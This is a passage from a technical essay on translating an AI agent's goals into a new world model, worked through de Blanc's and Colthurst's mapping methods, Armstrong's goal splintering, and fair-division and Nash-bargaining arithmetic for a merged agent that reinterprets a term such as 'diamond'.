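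*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) is more explicit about the choice. It proposes a map between the world models of different subjects and describes alignment as a design problem, in which someone has to choose which representations and which penalties for error to preserve. The proposal concerns two minds that need to understand each other, not one agent updating a goal, but the same choice arises in both cases, and someone still has to make it even when the mismatch score is low.

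### A line with ten times as many positions

Colthurst's larger objection was that de Blanc's formula may produce the wrong goal even when the map is right. Suppose the old model is a line with positions 0 to 9, and the utility of each position is its number, so the agent wants to reach the far end. The new model divides the same line into positions 0 to 99. The obvious map sends new positions 0–9 to old position 0, new positions 10–19 to old position 1, and so on.

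The translated utility is then a step function. Every position from 80 to 89 is worth 8, so an agent at 83 gains nothing by moving to 84. At position 90 it reaches the highest utility and has no reason to continue to the end of the line, nine positions away. In signal processing, this kind of distortion is called aliasing. Colthurst thought the agent would really want a smooth function, such as the position divided by 10.

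Someone replied that φ is probabilistic, so it need not produce the staircase. If φ matched new position 15 to old positions 1 and 2 with equal probability, position 15 would be worth 1.5. De Blanc's published matrix partly supports this reply. If the utility of each old square were its number, the five new squares would be worth 1, 2, 2.49, 3 and 4, with no flat step. But neither side worked out which map the criterion would choose for the longer line. A single move there covers a tenth of the distance it covered in the old model, which resembles the problem of unequal time steps that de Blanc left open.

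Colthurst's own proposal starts with a prior, a ranking of all possible utility functions by how plausible they are before considering the particular case. The agent picks the highest-ranked function for which the average utility of all the new positions that map to an old position equals the old position's utility. Dividing by 10 fails this test because positions 0–9 would average 0.45 instead of 0, but subtracting 0.45 from every value fixes this without changing any of the agent's choices. Position 99 is then worth 9.45, which is more than any old position. De Blanc's averaging could never give a new position a higher utility than every old one.

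Where does the prior come from? Colthurst's name for the source is "meta-preferences", and he admits that the name doesn't explain how to construct them. He gives three examples of what they might favour:

- **Smoothness:** states that the agent can easily turn into one another should have similar utilities.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping some states changes nothing about how the agent's actions work, it shouldn't change their utilities either.
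- **Simplicity:** a short, fast computer program should be able to calculate the utilities.

Whether carbon-14 diamonds should be valued like carbon-12 diamonds depends on which criteria are on this list. Simplicity favours giving both kinds the old value, since a program that ignores isotopes is shorter. Smoothness gives little guidance, because no easy action turns one isotope into the other. Symmetry would also support equal treatment, except that carbon-14 decays. A designer who cared about permanence could add a preference for stable things, which would favour carbon-12.

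Colthurst makes a similar point about risk. A robot may prefer a guaranteed amount of one resource to a 50% chance of twice as much. If it then discovers a second resource, its old goal doesn't determine whether it should be equally cautious about that one. He thinks there is no predetermined right answer, so a designer who hasn't thought about the question may get unexpected behaviour.

### Why the map has to be right almost everywhere

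Jessica Taylor uses the same averaging formula in *A sketch of a value learning sovereign*, which considers an AI that learns a person's values and pursues them with its own, better model of the world. Her φ maps whole histories, instead of single states, from the AI's ontology to the person's. She is pessimistic about it, mainly because the AI chooses among histories by their translated scores. If φ maps even one terrible history to a wonderful one, the AI may choose a plan that leads to the terrible one.

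Suppose an agent can choose between 10,000 plans. The map scores 9,999 of them correctly, and the best of these is worth 0.95. The remaining plan is a disaster worth 0, but the map gives it a score of 1. An agent that picked plans at random would choose the disaster about once in 10,000 tries, while an agent that maximises the score will choose it every time. An agent that searches more widely is also more likely to come across such a plan. Undervaluing a good plan usually does much less harm, because the agent can take the next best one.

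This weakens the case for de Blanc's criterion, which measures how well two models predict each other. Good predictive fit summed over all states does little to rule out a mistake about value in one of them. Taylor also expects difficulty with concepts like human autonomy, which seem harder to her than diamonds because they are partly about values and may not correspond to anything that helps an AI predict the world.

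One commenter on the post doubted that ontology mapping deserves separate work, because any credible method for inferring a person's goals would have to deal with it. Taylor came to partly agree. This doesn't help a merged agent much, because it starts with explicit goals and still has to map them to the new world model. Taylor's suggestion of acting cautiously might help. The agent could choose a policy that does at least as well as shutting down under every utility function it considers possible, so a single bad mapping would not be enough to justify a disastrous plan.

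*Implications of automated ontology identification* considers an algorithm that learns from cases people can label, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. The algorithm must never make the dangerous error of wrongly answering "yes", and it must correctly answer "yes" in at least one case beyond those people can label. One could then add that case to the examples, run the algorithm again, and repeat. According to the paper, this process might eventually answer questions that depend on human values, even though the original examples contained no information about those values.

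The write-up presents this as a reason for suspicion, not a proof of impossibility. A commenter found a gap in the argument. Each round could add only trivial cases, such as an old text with one more blank space at the end, so the process could go on forever without yielding anything interesting. The argument still supports the simpler point that a few easy examples may not contain the answer to a hard one.

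The discussion also describes such a hard case, in which a surgical robot finds a plan that leaves a pet dog in perfect health, except that its whole body is mirrored. Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, so the dog couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. Mirroring a diamond would do no harm. A map that had to reproduce what happens after the dog is fed would reveal the problem, so comparing predictions helps somewhat here. It would not help if the mirrored dog lived normally and its owner minded anyway.

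### Noticing that a goal has splintered

The methods of de Blanc and Colthurst always return an answer, while Stuart Armstrong's *Generalised models*, a sequence of posts from 2020 and 2021, focuses more on detecting when no single answer exists. Armstrong describes a model by its features, the environments where it applies, and the probabilities it assigns. A refinement is a better model that covers at least the same environments, with a map from the new environments back to the old ones. A translated goal must agree with the old goal wherever that map applies.

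Suppose every red object an agent has seen was a smooth cube and every blue one was a furry egg, and its goal is to have many red objects. (Armstrong adapts the example from Yudkowsky.) The old model records only colour, while the new one also records shape and texture. Counting red things, counting cubes and counting smooth things all match the old goal on everything seen so far. If the agent then finds a furry red cube, the first two counts include it and the third doesn't. A goal has splintered when the natural ways of extending it give different answers like this. Armstrong admits that the definition relies on loose notions of a simple or natural translation.

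Carbon-14 would splinter A's goal in the same way, since "carbon" and "carbon with six neutrons" describe nearly the same diamonds until someone makes diamonds from carbon-14. Armstrong advises an agent to become more conservative when its goal splinters, or to ask people which version they meant.

The sequence of changes also matters. Suppose an agent whose model records only colour moves into a world where some cubes are blue, and later starts to record shape. At each step, the natural translation of its goal is to keep counting red things. If it makes both changes at once, it has to ask whether the goal was ever about colour, because in the original setting the red things and the cubes were the same objects. Armstrong concludes that an agent should check for splintering against the model in which it first learned its goal, rather than against the latest translation. On this advice, a merged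 agent that revised its model many times would have to keep its ontology from the time of the merger.

He also tried to define the correspondence between models precisely. In the strict version, a set of possibilities in one model can't be more probable than the matching possibilities in the other, so translation neither loses nor creates probability. *Generalised models*, the post on imperfect correspondences, relaxes this rule because old theories are often slightly wrong. For example, Newtonian mechanics and relativity agree approximately at low energies, but relativity is more accurate where they differ. The post looks for a way to measure how imperfect a correspondence is.

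It is unclear how much the formal theory adds. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, by a category theorist, argues that Armstrong hasn't pinned down which transformations between models should count, and that deeper results need this first. The practical advice doesn't depend on the formal theory, but it does require someone who can tell the agent what "diamond" meant. A single agent with living designers can ask them, but the parties to a merger may have merged into the agent that is asking.

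## Who gains when a term is given a new meaning?

When a merged agent gives one party's term a new meaning, it can shift resources towards or away from that party, even though the contract's weights stay the same. The size and direction of the shift depend on the kind of change and on how quickly the party's utility flattens as it gets more of what it wants.

The calculations below are illustrations with no published source unless one is cited. They again use the merged agent that divides 100 units of resource between A's diamonds and B's staples, with each weight fixed at one half. Before any change, the agent makes 50 of each item, which gives each party a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

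### A broader term

Suppose the new ontology has one category of crystal where the old one had diamond, and the agent reads A's term as covering the whole category. One kind of crystal in it costs a quarter as much to make as the old diamonds. A unit of resource now makes four "diamonds", so if the agent spends *a* units on A and *b* units on B, it maximises

0.5 × √(4a) + 0.5 × √b, where a + b = 100.

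The best division is 80 units for A and 20 for B. A's term then equals √320, or 17.9, while B's utility falls from 7.07 to 4.47. B loses more than half of its staples even though the meaning of its term hasn't changed.

This result depends on the square root. The table repeats the calculation with other utility functions, each time using the same function for both parties.

| Utility of x items | Units for A before | Units for A after | "Diamonds" made | Staples made |
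|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | any division | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| √x | 50 | 80 | 320 | 20 |
| log x | 50 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| −1/x | 50 | 33 | 133 | 67 |

The value to A of one more unit of resource is the number of items it makes multiplied by the utility of one more item. With the kind of item that takes fewer resources to make, each unit makes four times as many items. But at the old 50–50 division A would already have 200 items instead of 50, so one more item usually adds less utility.

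With the square root, an extra item is worth half as much at 200 as at 50. An extra unit of resources now yields four times as many items, so it is worth 4 × ½ = 2 times as much as before, and the agent moves resources to A. With the logarithm, an extra item is worth a quarter as much, so the two effects cancel and the allocation stays the same. With −1/x, an extra item is worth a sixteenth as much. A's utility is now so close to its maximum of zero that the agent does better by making staples. With a linear function, an extra item is always worth the same, so all the resources go to A.

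The direction of the move depends only on A's curve. B's curve affects how far the agent moves, since the agent stops sooner if B's utility drops steeply as it loses staples.

A discovery that makes A's term take more resources to satisfy has the opposite effect. If the agent reads "diamond" as a kind that takes four times the resources to produce, A's share falls to 20 with the square root and to 0 with the straight line. It stays at 50 with the logarithm and rises to 67 with −1/x, where B gives up resources to offset part of A's loss.

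The straight-line case resembles the merger that Dai thought a party would refuse, except that B has already handed over its assets by the time of the discovery.

### The same curves in the theory of fair division

Similar curves appear in Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter on the economics of fair division. Moulin considers an arbitrator who ranks outcomes by several people's utilities. He requires that people who are unaffected by a choice have no influence on it, that multiplying everyone's utility by the same number changes nothing, and that evening out two people's utilities never makes an outcome worse. With a continuity assumption, the arbitrator can then rank outcomes only by adding up powers of the utilities with a positive exponent of at most 1, their logarithms, or negative powers with a minus sign in front, such as −1/x. In a merger the curves belong to the parties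 rather than to an arbitrator, but the arithmetic is the same if item counts replace Moulin's utilities.

One of the chapter's exercises divides $100 between two people whose utilities for money are √x and 2√x. An arbitrator who maximizes total utility gives the second person $80, which is the 80–20 division above. One who wants equal utilities gives that person only $20. A's share also approaches 20 units as the parties' utility curves flatten faster, because 20 units yield 80 easy-to-make diamonds and the other 80 yield the same number of staples.

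Moulin also shows that a person can gain by exaggerating the scale of their utility when the arbitrator adds utilities, and by understating it when the arbitrator equalises them. Neither helps when the arbitrator adds the logarithms of the utilities. The chapter treats this as strategic behaviour, but giving A's term a new meaning can rescale it in the same way without anyone lying.

The logarithm protects B less well when the parties share several resources. In another of Moulin's examples, Jones and Smith both need a mixture of two goods, in different proportions. With 12 units of each good, they each get a utility of 8. Then 12 more units of the good that Jones uses more heavily arrive. An arbitrator who maximizes the sum of utilities now gives Jones a utility of 24 and Smith 0, and one who maximizes the sum of their logarithms gives them 12 and 6. Smith loses in both cases, although there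 is more to share. A discovery that made A's term easier to satisfy could hurt B in the same way if both terms drew on the same scarce input.

When there are several resources to share, a change in the value of one can also leave everyone as well off as before. Moulin describes Ann and Bob sharing two vitamins, 10 grams of each, to make a compound they both need. At first a gram of either vitamin yields one unit for either person, and the fair result is 10 units each. Tests then show that Bob gets only half a unit from a gram of the second vitamin. The arbitrator can give Bob all of the first vitamin and Ann all of the second, and both still have 10 units. Any rule that strictly prefers less inequality still chooses 10 units each. So if a narrower reading of "diamond" ruled out one source of diamonds, A might lose nothing, provided another source remained and B could easily do without the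 remaining one.

### A term that covers things that already exist

A broader reading can also hurt the party it seems to favour. Suppose it adds no way to make diamonds with less of the resource, but counts 30 existing crystals as diamonds, so A's count starts at 30. With any of the flattening curves in the table, the agent equalises the two counts by making 35 more diamonds and 65 staples. A's share of the resource falls from 50 to 35. If the reading counted 100 existing crystals, the agent would make no more diamonds for A.

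The logarithm doesn't protect the parties here, because it makes the agent indifferent to the scale of a party's count but not to its starting point. Moulin finds the same pattern when arbitrators add up logarithms, since people gain by raising the zero from which the arbitrator measures their utility. If a new reading counts crystals A never asked for in A's favor, it lowers A's zero, which works against A.

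### A split term

When a category splits, the agent has to decide how the new kinds enter the sum. Suppose it distinguishes carbon-12 diamonds from carbon-14 diamonds, and that both cost one unit each. (Carbon-14 is actually very rare, but equal costs keep the arithmetic simple.) With square-root utilities, there are at least three readings of A's old term, √d:

| Reading | A's term becomes | Units for A | Units for B |
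|---|---|---|---|
| Count both kinds together | √(d₁ + d₂) | 50 | 50 |
| Full weight for each kind | √d₁ + √d₂ | 67 | 33 |
| Half weight for each kind | ½√d₁ + ½√d₂ | 33 | 67 |

Here d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of the two kinds. Full weight makes A's term easier to satisfy. The 50 units that used to score 7.07 now make 25 diamonds of each kind, which score 5 + 5 = 10, the same as if each diamond took half as many units to make. Half weight makes the term harder to satisfy, because A now needs 50 diamonds of each kind to score 7.07, which takes 100 units instead of 50.

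Giving each kind half weight is neutral if the curve is a logarithm, because A keeps 50 units, 25 for each kind. With a square root, each kind needs a weight of about 0.71 to leave A at 50, and with a straight line it needs a weight of 1. The fair way to divide a weight therefore depends on the curve, which complicates any rule that adjusts the weights after a change.

Full weight would also make A's share depend on how finely the merged agent happens to classify crystals, which has nothing to do with how much A wanted diamonds. If the new ontology distinguished ten kinds of diamond, each with full weight, the sum would have eleven equal terms, ten of them A's. A would get 91 units under any of the flattening curves.

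Both weighted readings also make A prefer a mix of the two kinds. Under full weight, one diamond of each kind scores 2 and two of the same kind score 1.41, whereas the original term would have scored both pairs at 1.41. Counting the kinds together avoids this, and it is the only one of the three readings that leaves the division unchanged whatever the curve. But it assumes that A would have wanted both kinds, which the original term does not determine.

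### An empty term

If nothing in the new ontology fits A's term, then with square-root utilities the term is 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent turns all 100 units into staples. A gets nothing, and B's utility rises from 7.07 to 10, though not because of anything B did or learned. B would have had the same utility if it had fought A and won without any damage.

The other two flattening curves, log x and −1/x, fall without limit as x approaches zero. If nothing can count toward A's term, the whole sum is minus infinity for every plan, and the merged agent can no longer rank plans. The curves that protected B when diamonds became easier to make therefore leave the contract unusable in this case unless the agent is given an extra instruction. One such instruction, "ignore a term that cannot be satisfied", gives B everything.

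An agent would seldom be certain that a term is empty. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that diamonds as A described them can exist, and treats A's term as a constant if they cannot. This has the same effect as cutting A's weight to a tenth. A's share falls to about 1 unit out of 100 with square-root utilities, 9 with logarithmic utilities, and 24 with −1/x. The faster the parties' utilities flatten, the more resources the agent gives to a term it probably cannot satisfy.

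### Which measure shows a gain?

So far "A gains" has meant that A's term scores higher or that A gets more of the resource. A can gain in either sense without getting what it bargained for.

Suppose, in the cheaper-crystal example with square-root utilities, that A wanted only the old kind of diamond. The merged agent spends 80 units on A and makes 320 cheap crystals, since each unit makes four of them but only one old diamond. A's term rises from 7.07 to 17.9, but its utility by A's original meaning falls from 7.07 to 0. B's term, whose meaning never changed, falls from 7.07 to 4.47. The merged agent's weighted sum rises from 7.07 to 11.2, even though both parties are worse off than when they merged.

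There are also cases between this one and the one where A is happy with any crystal. Suppose A values each easier-to-make crystal at some fraction of an old diamond. If that fraction is above 50/320, or about 0.16, the 320 crystals are worth more to A than its original 50 diamonds. But making these crystals is only a good use of A's own resources if the fraction is above 0.25, because a unit that makes four of them could have made one old diamond. If the fraction is 0.2, the 320 crystals are worth 64 old diamonds to A, so it gains the equivalent of 14 even though the agent is making the wrong kind. Spending the same 80 units on old diamonds would have given A 80.

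A translation that allows for doubt would help A only a little. Under de Blanc's averaging formula, the agent might match a crystal of the cheap kind to "diamond" with a probability of 0.7. If it is unsure about the whole kind at once, it averages two utilities, one for a world in which all the crystals count as diamonds and one for a world in which only the old diamonds do. Its best plan gives A about 68 units and spends about 5 of them on old diamonds as a hedge. By the original meaning of "diamond", A's utility is then √5.2, or about 2.3, instead of 7.07. B ends up with 32 staples.

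Emptying A's term deprived A of 50 diamonds only if A would have carried its goal over to six-proton carbon. If A cared only about carbon with no parts, the 7.07 it expected at the merger rested on a mistake about physics, and even a perfectly loyal agent could have done nothing for A.

The term "diamond" has actually been redefined in this way. In July 2018, the US Federal Trade Commission removed the word "natural" from the definition of diamond in its Jewelry Guides, which advise sellers on how to avoid deceiving customers. Mondaq's *Recent changes to the Commission's jewelry rules add new facets* explains that laboratories had for some time been making gems that were chemically and structurally identical to mined ones and cost much less. The wider definition benefits buyers who care only about the crystal, but buyers who want a mined stone would lose if they had only the word to go on.

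That buyer has some protection, because the FTC insists, in warning letters to sellers, that they disclose when a stone isn't mined. Its guides also reserve terms like "laboratory-grown" for stones with essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties as the natural stone, a test that cubic boron nitride would fail as a diamond. So the wider meaning of "diamond" has a limit, and sellers still have to distinguish laboratory-made stones from mined ones. A's term in the merged agent's sum is a single count, so once the agent has added the two kinds of stone together, the difference between them is lost.

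### Which parties are exposed?

A party is more exposed if its term is parochial, meaning tied to a particular place, origin or way of describing things. "Mined diamond from the northern pit, cut by hand" relies on several distinctions, and a new ontology could drop any of them or show that it never applied. If a term relies on five distinctions, each with an independent 90% chance of surviving, the whole term has only a 59% chance of surviving, compared with 90% for a term that relies on just one of them.

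Narrowly defined terms are also easy to satisfy with substitutes. An efficient model is more likely to put an excluded item in the same category as the wanted one when the two are similar, and the excluded item is often excluded because it is the cheaper version. A party that wants any hard crystal loses little if the model groups them all as "hard crystal".

A wide term covers more kinds of thing, so it is more likely that one of them turns out to take few resources to produce. If utilities flatten slowly, resources then move to that term from the other parties. B's losses in the first table came entirely from a discovery about A's term. A party whose own concept is perfectly stable can therefore still lose because of other parties' concepts, and choosing its own words carefully does little to prevent this.

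The risk to each party also depends on whose concepts the merged agent kept. If the agent adopts B's ontology, B's term needs no translation, so only A risks a bad one. Even an unbiased translation can leave A worse off. De Blanc's formula averages, so a vague match pulls A's values towards the middle. Suppose the map recovers the true number of diamonds, d, with probability 0.4 and otherwise returns one fixed state from the old ontology, whatever the agent does. A's term then becomes 0.4 × √d plus a constant, so extra diamonds raise it only 40% as much as before.

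Rescaling one term has the same effect as changing its weight. Here it effectively cuts A's weight to 0.4 of what the parties agreed, and A's share falls from 50 units to 14. The agent would not have judged diamonds less important, and its map might contain no error that a designer could point to. If it had replaced both parties' ontologies with a third and translated both terms equally badly, the two factors would cancel and the division would stay at 50–50.

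## Can one translation rule for all terms keep the bargain intact?

The blurred map cut A's share from 50 units to 14 because it blurred only one party's term. A contract could guard against this by requiring the merged agent to translate every term with the same map. This rule preserves the weights, as a short proof shows, but a party can still lose much of what it bargained for. The proof and the arithmetic below have no published source except where the text names one.

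### Why a shared map preserves the weights

The merged agent could use de Blanc's formula, which averages the old states' utilities, in two ways. It could translate each party's term and then add up the results, or it could translate the compromise utility function as a whole. Translating the whole function gives a new state s the value

sum over old states o of φ(o given s) × [w_A × u_A(o) + w_B × u_B(o)],

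where w_A and w_B are the weights and u_A and u_B the parties' old utilities. Multiplying out the bracket and collecting each party's part gives

w_A × [sum over o of φ(o given s) × u_A(o)] + w_B × [sum over o of φ(o given s) × u_B(o)].

The two brackets are now the parties' translated utilities, and their weights are unchanged. So the order of merging and translating makes no difference.

Suppose one old state is worth 1 to A and 0 to B, and another is worth 0 to A and 1 to B. The compromise gives A weight 0.6 and B weight 0.4, and a new state matches the first old state with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. If the terms are translated first, the new state is worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, and the weighted sum is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. If they are merged first, the old states are worth 0.6 and 0.4, and the new state is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

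Critch and Russell use the same step to derive fixed weights for parties with the same beliefs. They factor out the shared probabilities and then use the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. A shared map works the same way because it is a shared belief about which old state a new one corresponds to. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) calls Harsanyi's weights "context-free" because they apply in every state and under every policy.

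Economists call an option redundant if there is a lottery over the other options that every party finds exactly as good. Under a shared map, every new state in this proof is redundant, and φ supplies the lottery. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use such indifferences to prove a version of Harsanyi's theorem. If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner acting for them must be too, and this fixes the planner's value for a redundant option once the other options have values. So once the parties accept φ, the merged agent has no freedom in valuing the new states. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) imposes a related condition on group decisions under uncertainty. If the parties' preferences change only over redundant acts, the group's ranking of the other acts must stay the same.

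The proof needs a rule that averages. Colthurst's rule, which picks the most plausible utility function that fits the old values, may not have this property, because the simplest function that fits the merged goal need not be the sum of the simplest functions that fit its parts.

The proof also fails for a product of the parties' expected utilities. In the example, both old states have a product of 0 because one party's utility is 0 in each. If a new state matches each of them with probability one half, translating the product gives 0, while translating the utilities and then multiplying them gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

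### When each party has its own map

The proof also fails if the agent translates A's term with one map and B's with another. Suppose A's map matches a new state to A's best old state, and B's map matches the same new state to B's best old state. Each party's translated utility is then 1, so the weighted sum is also 1, although no old state scored above 0.6. The agent will therefore go to great lengths to bring the new state about.

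This may be an error that gives both parties full credit for something only one of them can have, or it may be a real discovery. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange and at first think they must divide it or fight over it. On reflection, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. In the extreme case, where neither cares at all about the other's part, both go from getting half of what they wanted to getting all of it.

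A shared averaging map misses this gain. In the old ontology, any fraction of the orange that one party got was lost to the other. If each party's utility is the fraction it receives, the utilities add up to 1 in every old division and in every average of old divisions. The map would therefore assign "seeds to the arborist, rind to the baker" no higher total utility than an even split, and a merged agent that relied on it would have no reason to peel the orange. So the shared map prevents false double credit but misses real gains of the same form, while separate maps allow both.

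### Two parties in the corridor

Applying the same map to both terms can also affect the parties unequally. Suppose de Blanc's corridor robot is a merged agent serving two parties with equal weights. One wants it to stand at the right end of the corridor, and the other wants it on the second square from the left. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares instead of four, and it applies de Blanc's published map to both terms.

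| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to the right-end party | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to the second-square party | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

The weights are unchanged, as the proof requires, and translating the old weighted sum directly gives the same bottom row. The right-end party's goal is still exact, but the second-square party's goal now also includes the middle square, at about half the value of the square it asked for.

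The difference comes from the agent's sensors, which identify the two ends of the corridor but not the squares in between. Neither party bargained over what the agent could detect.

As a result, if something blocks both parties' favourite squares, the agent goes to the middle square, where it earns credit for the second-square party and none for the other. If it instead walks back and forth between the two favourites, it crosses the second square once, the right end once and the middle square twice in each full lap. The second-square party's term then gets about 2.0 per lap and the right-end party's gets 1, whereas each got 1 in the old corridor.

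Whether the second-square party has gained depends on what it meant. If it wanted the robot one step from the left wall, the credit for the middle square has no value to it, and the agent will sometimes choose that square anyway. A third party that had wanted old square 3 would value the middle square at 0.496. The small difference from 0.503 comes from the randomness of de Blanc's search.

### Three things that "intact" could mean

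The shared map covers what states are worth but doesn't limit which states the agent can reach, and the bargain depends on both. When diamonds take only a quarter of the resources to make, the map can match 320 new crystals to the old state "320 diamonds" without error. That state was in the old ontology, with the same utility it has now, but 100 units of resource couldn't produce it then.

The parties could reasonably have meant that an intact bargain keeps the same weights, the same division of resources, or the same utility for A as they agreed. Here is what each interpretation requires when diamonds cost a quarter as much, with square-root utilities.

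| What the agent keeps | Units for A and B | A's utility | B's utility | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 80 / 20 | 17.9 | 4.47 | 0.50 |
| The resource shares | 50 / 50 | 14.1 | 7.07 | 0.33 |
| A's agreed utility, with the rest going to B | 12.5 / 87.5 | 7.07 | 9.35 | 0.16 |

To keep the 50–50 split, the agent has to change the weights. Spending a units on A now produces 2√a of utility instead of √a, so A's weight must be half of B's, which makes the weights one third and two thirds. B then keeps exactly what it had, and A gets the whole benefit of the discovery.

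Keeping A's utility at 7.07 takes only 12.5 units, which make the 50 diamonds A agreed to. If B also keeps its 50 units, 37.5 are left over. The bargain doesn't assign them to either party, because the parties didn't expect a surplus and never discussed one. Giving them all to A produces the second row of the table, and giving them all to B produces the third. The agent could also raise both parties' utility by the same proportion, to 8.94 each, by giving 20 units to A and 80 to B.

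This third meaning has another problem when diamonds turn out to be harder to make than expected. If they need four times the resources, all 100 units make only 25 diamonds, for a utility of 5. No division can then give A its 7.07, and an agent instructed to try would leave B with nothing.

One way to choose between the three is to ask what the parties would have accepted if they had known about the cheap crystal beforehand. A fight with even odds and no damage would then have been worth 10 to A (half of √400) and still 5 to B, so each would have needed at least 25 units to prefer the merger. The 80–20 division gives B less than that and the 12.5–87.5 division gives A less, so only equal shares would have persuaded both to sign. This test is only hypothetical, since both parties gave up their assets long ago, but it suggests that keeping the weights is the worst guide to what B agreed to.

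### Resetting the weights after each change

A contract could instead include a procedure for recalculating the weights. Peitler and Schlag propose relative utilitarianism, which rescales each party's utilities so that the party's worst option is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, then adds them up. In the diamond example, A's best option is for the agent to spend everything on diamonds, which used to give A a utility of 10 and now gives 20. The rescaling therefore halves A's weight relative to B's, to one third against two thirds, and the division returns to 50–50.

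They also state that adding or removing "comparable" options causes no adjustment, so the ranking of the other options stays the same. An added option is comparable if each party has some mixture of the existing options that it likes exactly as much, which means the new option is no better than the party's old best and no worse than its old worst. The cheap crystal isn't comparable for A, since it makes possible something twice as good as A's old best. Under a shared averaging map, every new state is comparable to the full set of old states, which also explains why the weights stay the same.

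The drawback is that the weights now depend on options the agent would never choose. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that relative utilitarianism is sensitive to adding or deleting dominated alternatives, meaning options that are worse for someone and better for nobody, and traces the observation to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose the merged agent discovers a way to bring about an outcome that gives A a utility of −10 and doesn't benefit B. A's range doubles from 10 to 20, so A's weight halves and its share falls from 50 units to 20, even though the agent will never bring about that outcome.

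Peitler and Schlag's bargaining version avoids this by counting only options that leave every party at least as well off as it would be without an agreement. This excludes the harmful option, so the division is 50–50 both before and after the cheap crystal. But the agent now needs a record of what would have happened without an agreement.

### Nash's bargaining solution

The best-known rule that relies on such a record comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. His solution picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains:

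(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B).

Here d_A and d_B, together called the disagreement point, are the utilities the parties would have if they failed to agree. London and Mohseni list the four requirements that together single out this rule. It must choose an outcome that can't be improved for one party without making the other worse off, and it must treat symmetric parties alike. Its choice must also stay the same when unchosen options are removed, and when the zero or unit of a party's utility scale changes.

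The last requirement is attractive for a merged agent. In the diamond example, with a fight as the disagreement point, the agent originally maximises (√a − 5) × (√b − 5), and the best division is 50–50. When diamonds become four times cheaper, A's gain becomes 2√a − 10, which is twice the old gain. The product therefore doubles for every division, and the best division is still 50–50.

Other changes that alter the division under a weighted sum also only rescale A's gains. The blurred map that left A with 0.4 × √d plus a constant multiplies every possible gain by 0.4, so A keeps 50 units instead of falling to 14. If a new ontology distinguishes ten kinds of diamond and gives each its own full term, the most utility A can get from a given amount of resource rises by a factor of √10. A again keeps 50 units, compared with 91 under the weighted sum.

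Parties of unequal strength can also use this rule. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) applies Nash's solution to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, treating the theories as the bargainers. It raises each theory's gain to the power of the person's confidence in that theory. If A and B used powers of 0.6 and 0.4 and would get nothing without a deal, they would divide the 100 units 60–40, even if diamonds became cheaper.

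#### The disagreement point has to be translated too

The protection against rescaling works only if the agent translates the disagreement point along with the term. Suppose the contract records that point as 5 and 5, and nobody updates the numbers. After the discovery the agent maximises (2√a − 5) × (√b − 5), and A's share drops to 38 units. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, a party that stands to gain little from agreement has a stronger bargaining position. The outdated number makes A appear to gain a great deal from agreement, which weakens its position.

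They find it unclear what the disagreement point should be for moral theories, which bargain only metaphorically. One of their suggestions is to choose one theory by lottery and let it have its way completely. For two parties with even odds, this gives the same utilities as a fight without damage. The parties to a merger really did bargain, so there was a fact about what would have happened if they had failed to agree. After the merger, the agent has to describe that war, which never took place, in its new ontology.

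This matters most when a reading moves the starting point of a party's count. If the agent decides that 30 existing crystals were diamonds all along, A's term becomes √(30 + a), which is not a rescaling of the old term. If the disagreement point stays at 5 for each party, A receives 35 units, exactly as it does with the weighted sum. If the agent instead re-evaluates the hypothetical war using the new count, A could have expected 8.44 from fighting, since the 30 crystals would count even if it lost, and it now receives about 59 units. So under the same reading of "diamond", A ends up with 15 fewer units than before or 9 more, depending on whether the agent recalculates the disagreement point.

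A change in the utility curve itself also changes the division. If the new reading makes A's utility proportional to the number of diamonds, A gets about 63 units, even when the disagreement point is translated correctly.

#### Terms that are empty or almost empty

If the agent is certain that A's term refers to nothing, A's gain is 0 whatever the agent does, so the product of the gains is 0 for every plan. The agent then has no reason to prefer making 100 staples to making none. Telling it to ignore parties that can't gain would give everything to B, as the weighted sum does.

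A term that almost certainly refers to nothing causes the opposite problem. Suppose the chance that diamonds as A described them can exist is one in a billion. This multiplies all of A's possible gains by one billionth. Nash's rule ignores such rescaling, so the agent will spend half of its resources on fundamental carbon, as it would at any probability above zero. With the weighted sum, A's share had already fallen to about 1 unit when the probability was 10%. Nash's rule therefore gives an almost empty term the same protection it gives a party whose term has a blurred translation.

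#### More options can still hurt someone

The closest published result on bargaining when outcomes split is London and Mohseni's theorem about the Nash bargaining solution. Two parties in symmetric positions first divide a single good and then discover that it has two parts, which they can allocate separately. The theorem assumes that each party's old utility for a share equals the utility it expects from the same share of both parts. If there is some chance that they will value the parts differently, both expect to do better after the split.

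This is encouraging for a merged agent, but the conditions are narrow. The result covers expected payoffs and symmetric parties, who apply Nash's rule afresh after the discovery instead of keeping old weights. London and Mohseni also explain the result by saying that each party's Nash payoff never falls when more outcomes become possible, but this isn't true in general. Moulin's case of Jones and Smith is a counterexample, because maximising a sum of logarithms is the same as maximising Nash's product when the disagreement point is zero. In that case, 12 more units of one good cut Smith's utility from 8 to 6.

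#### An agent that would keep tossing coins

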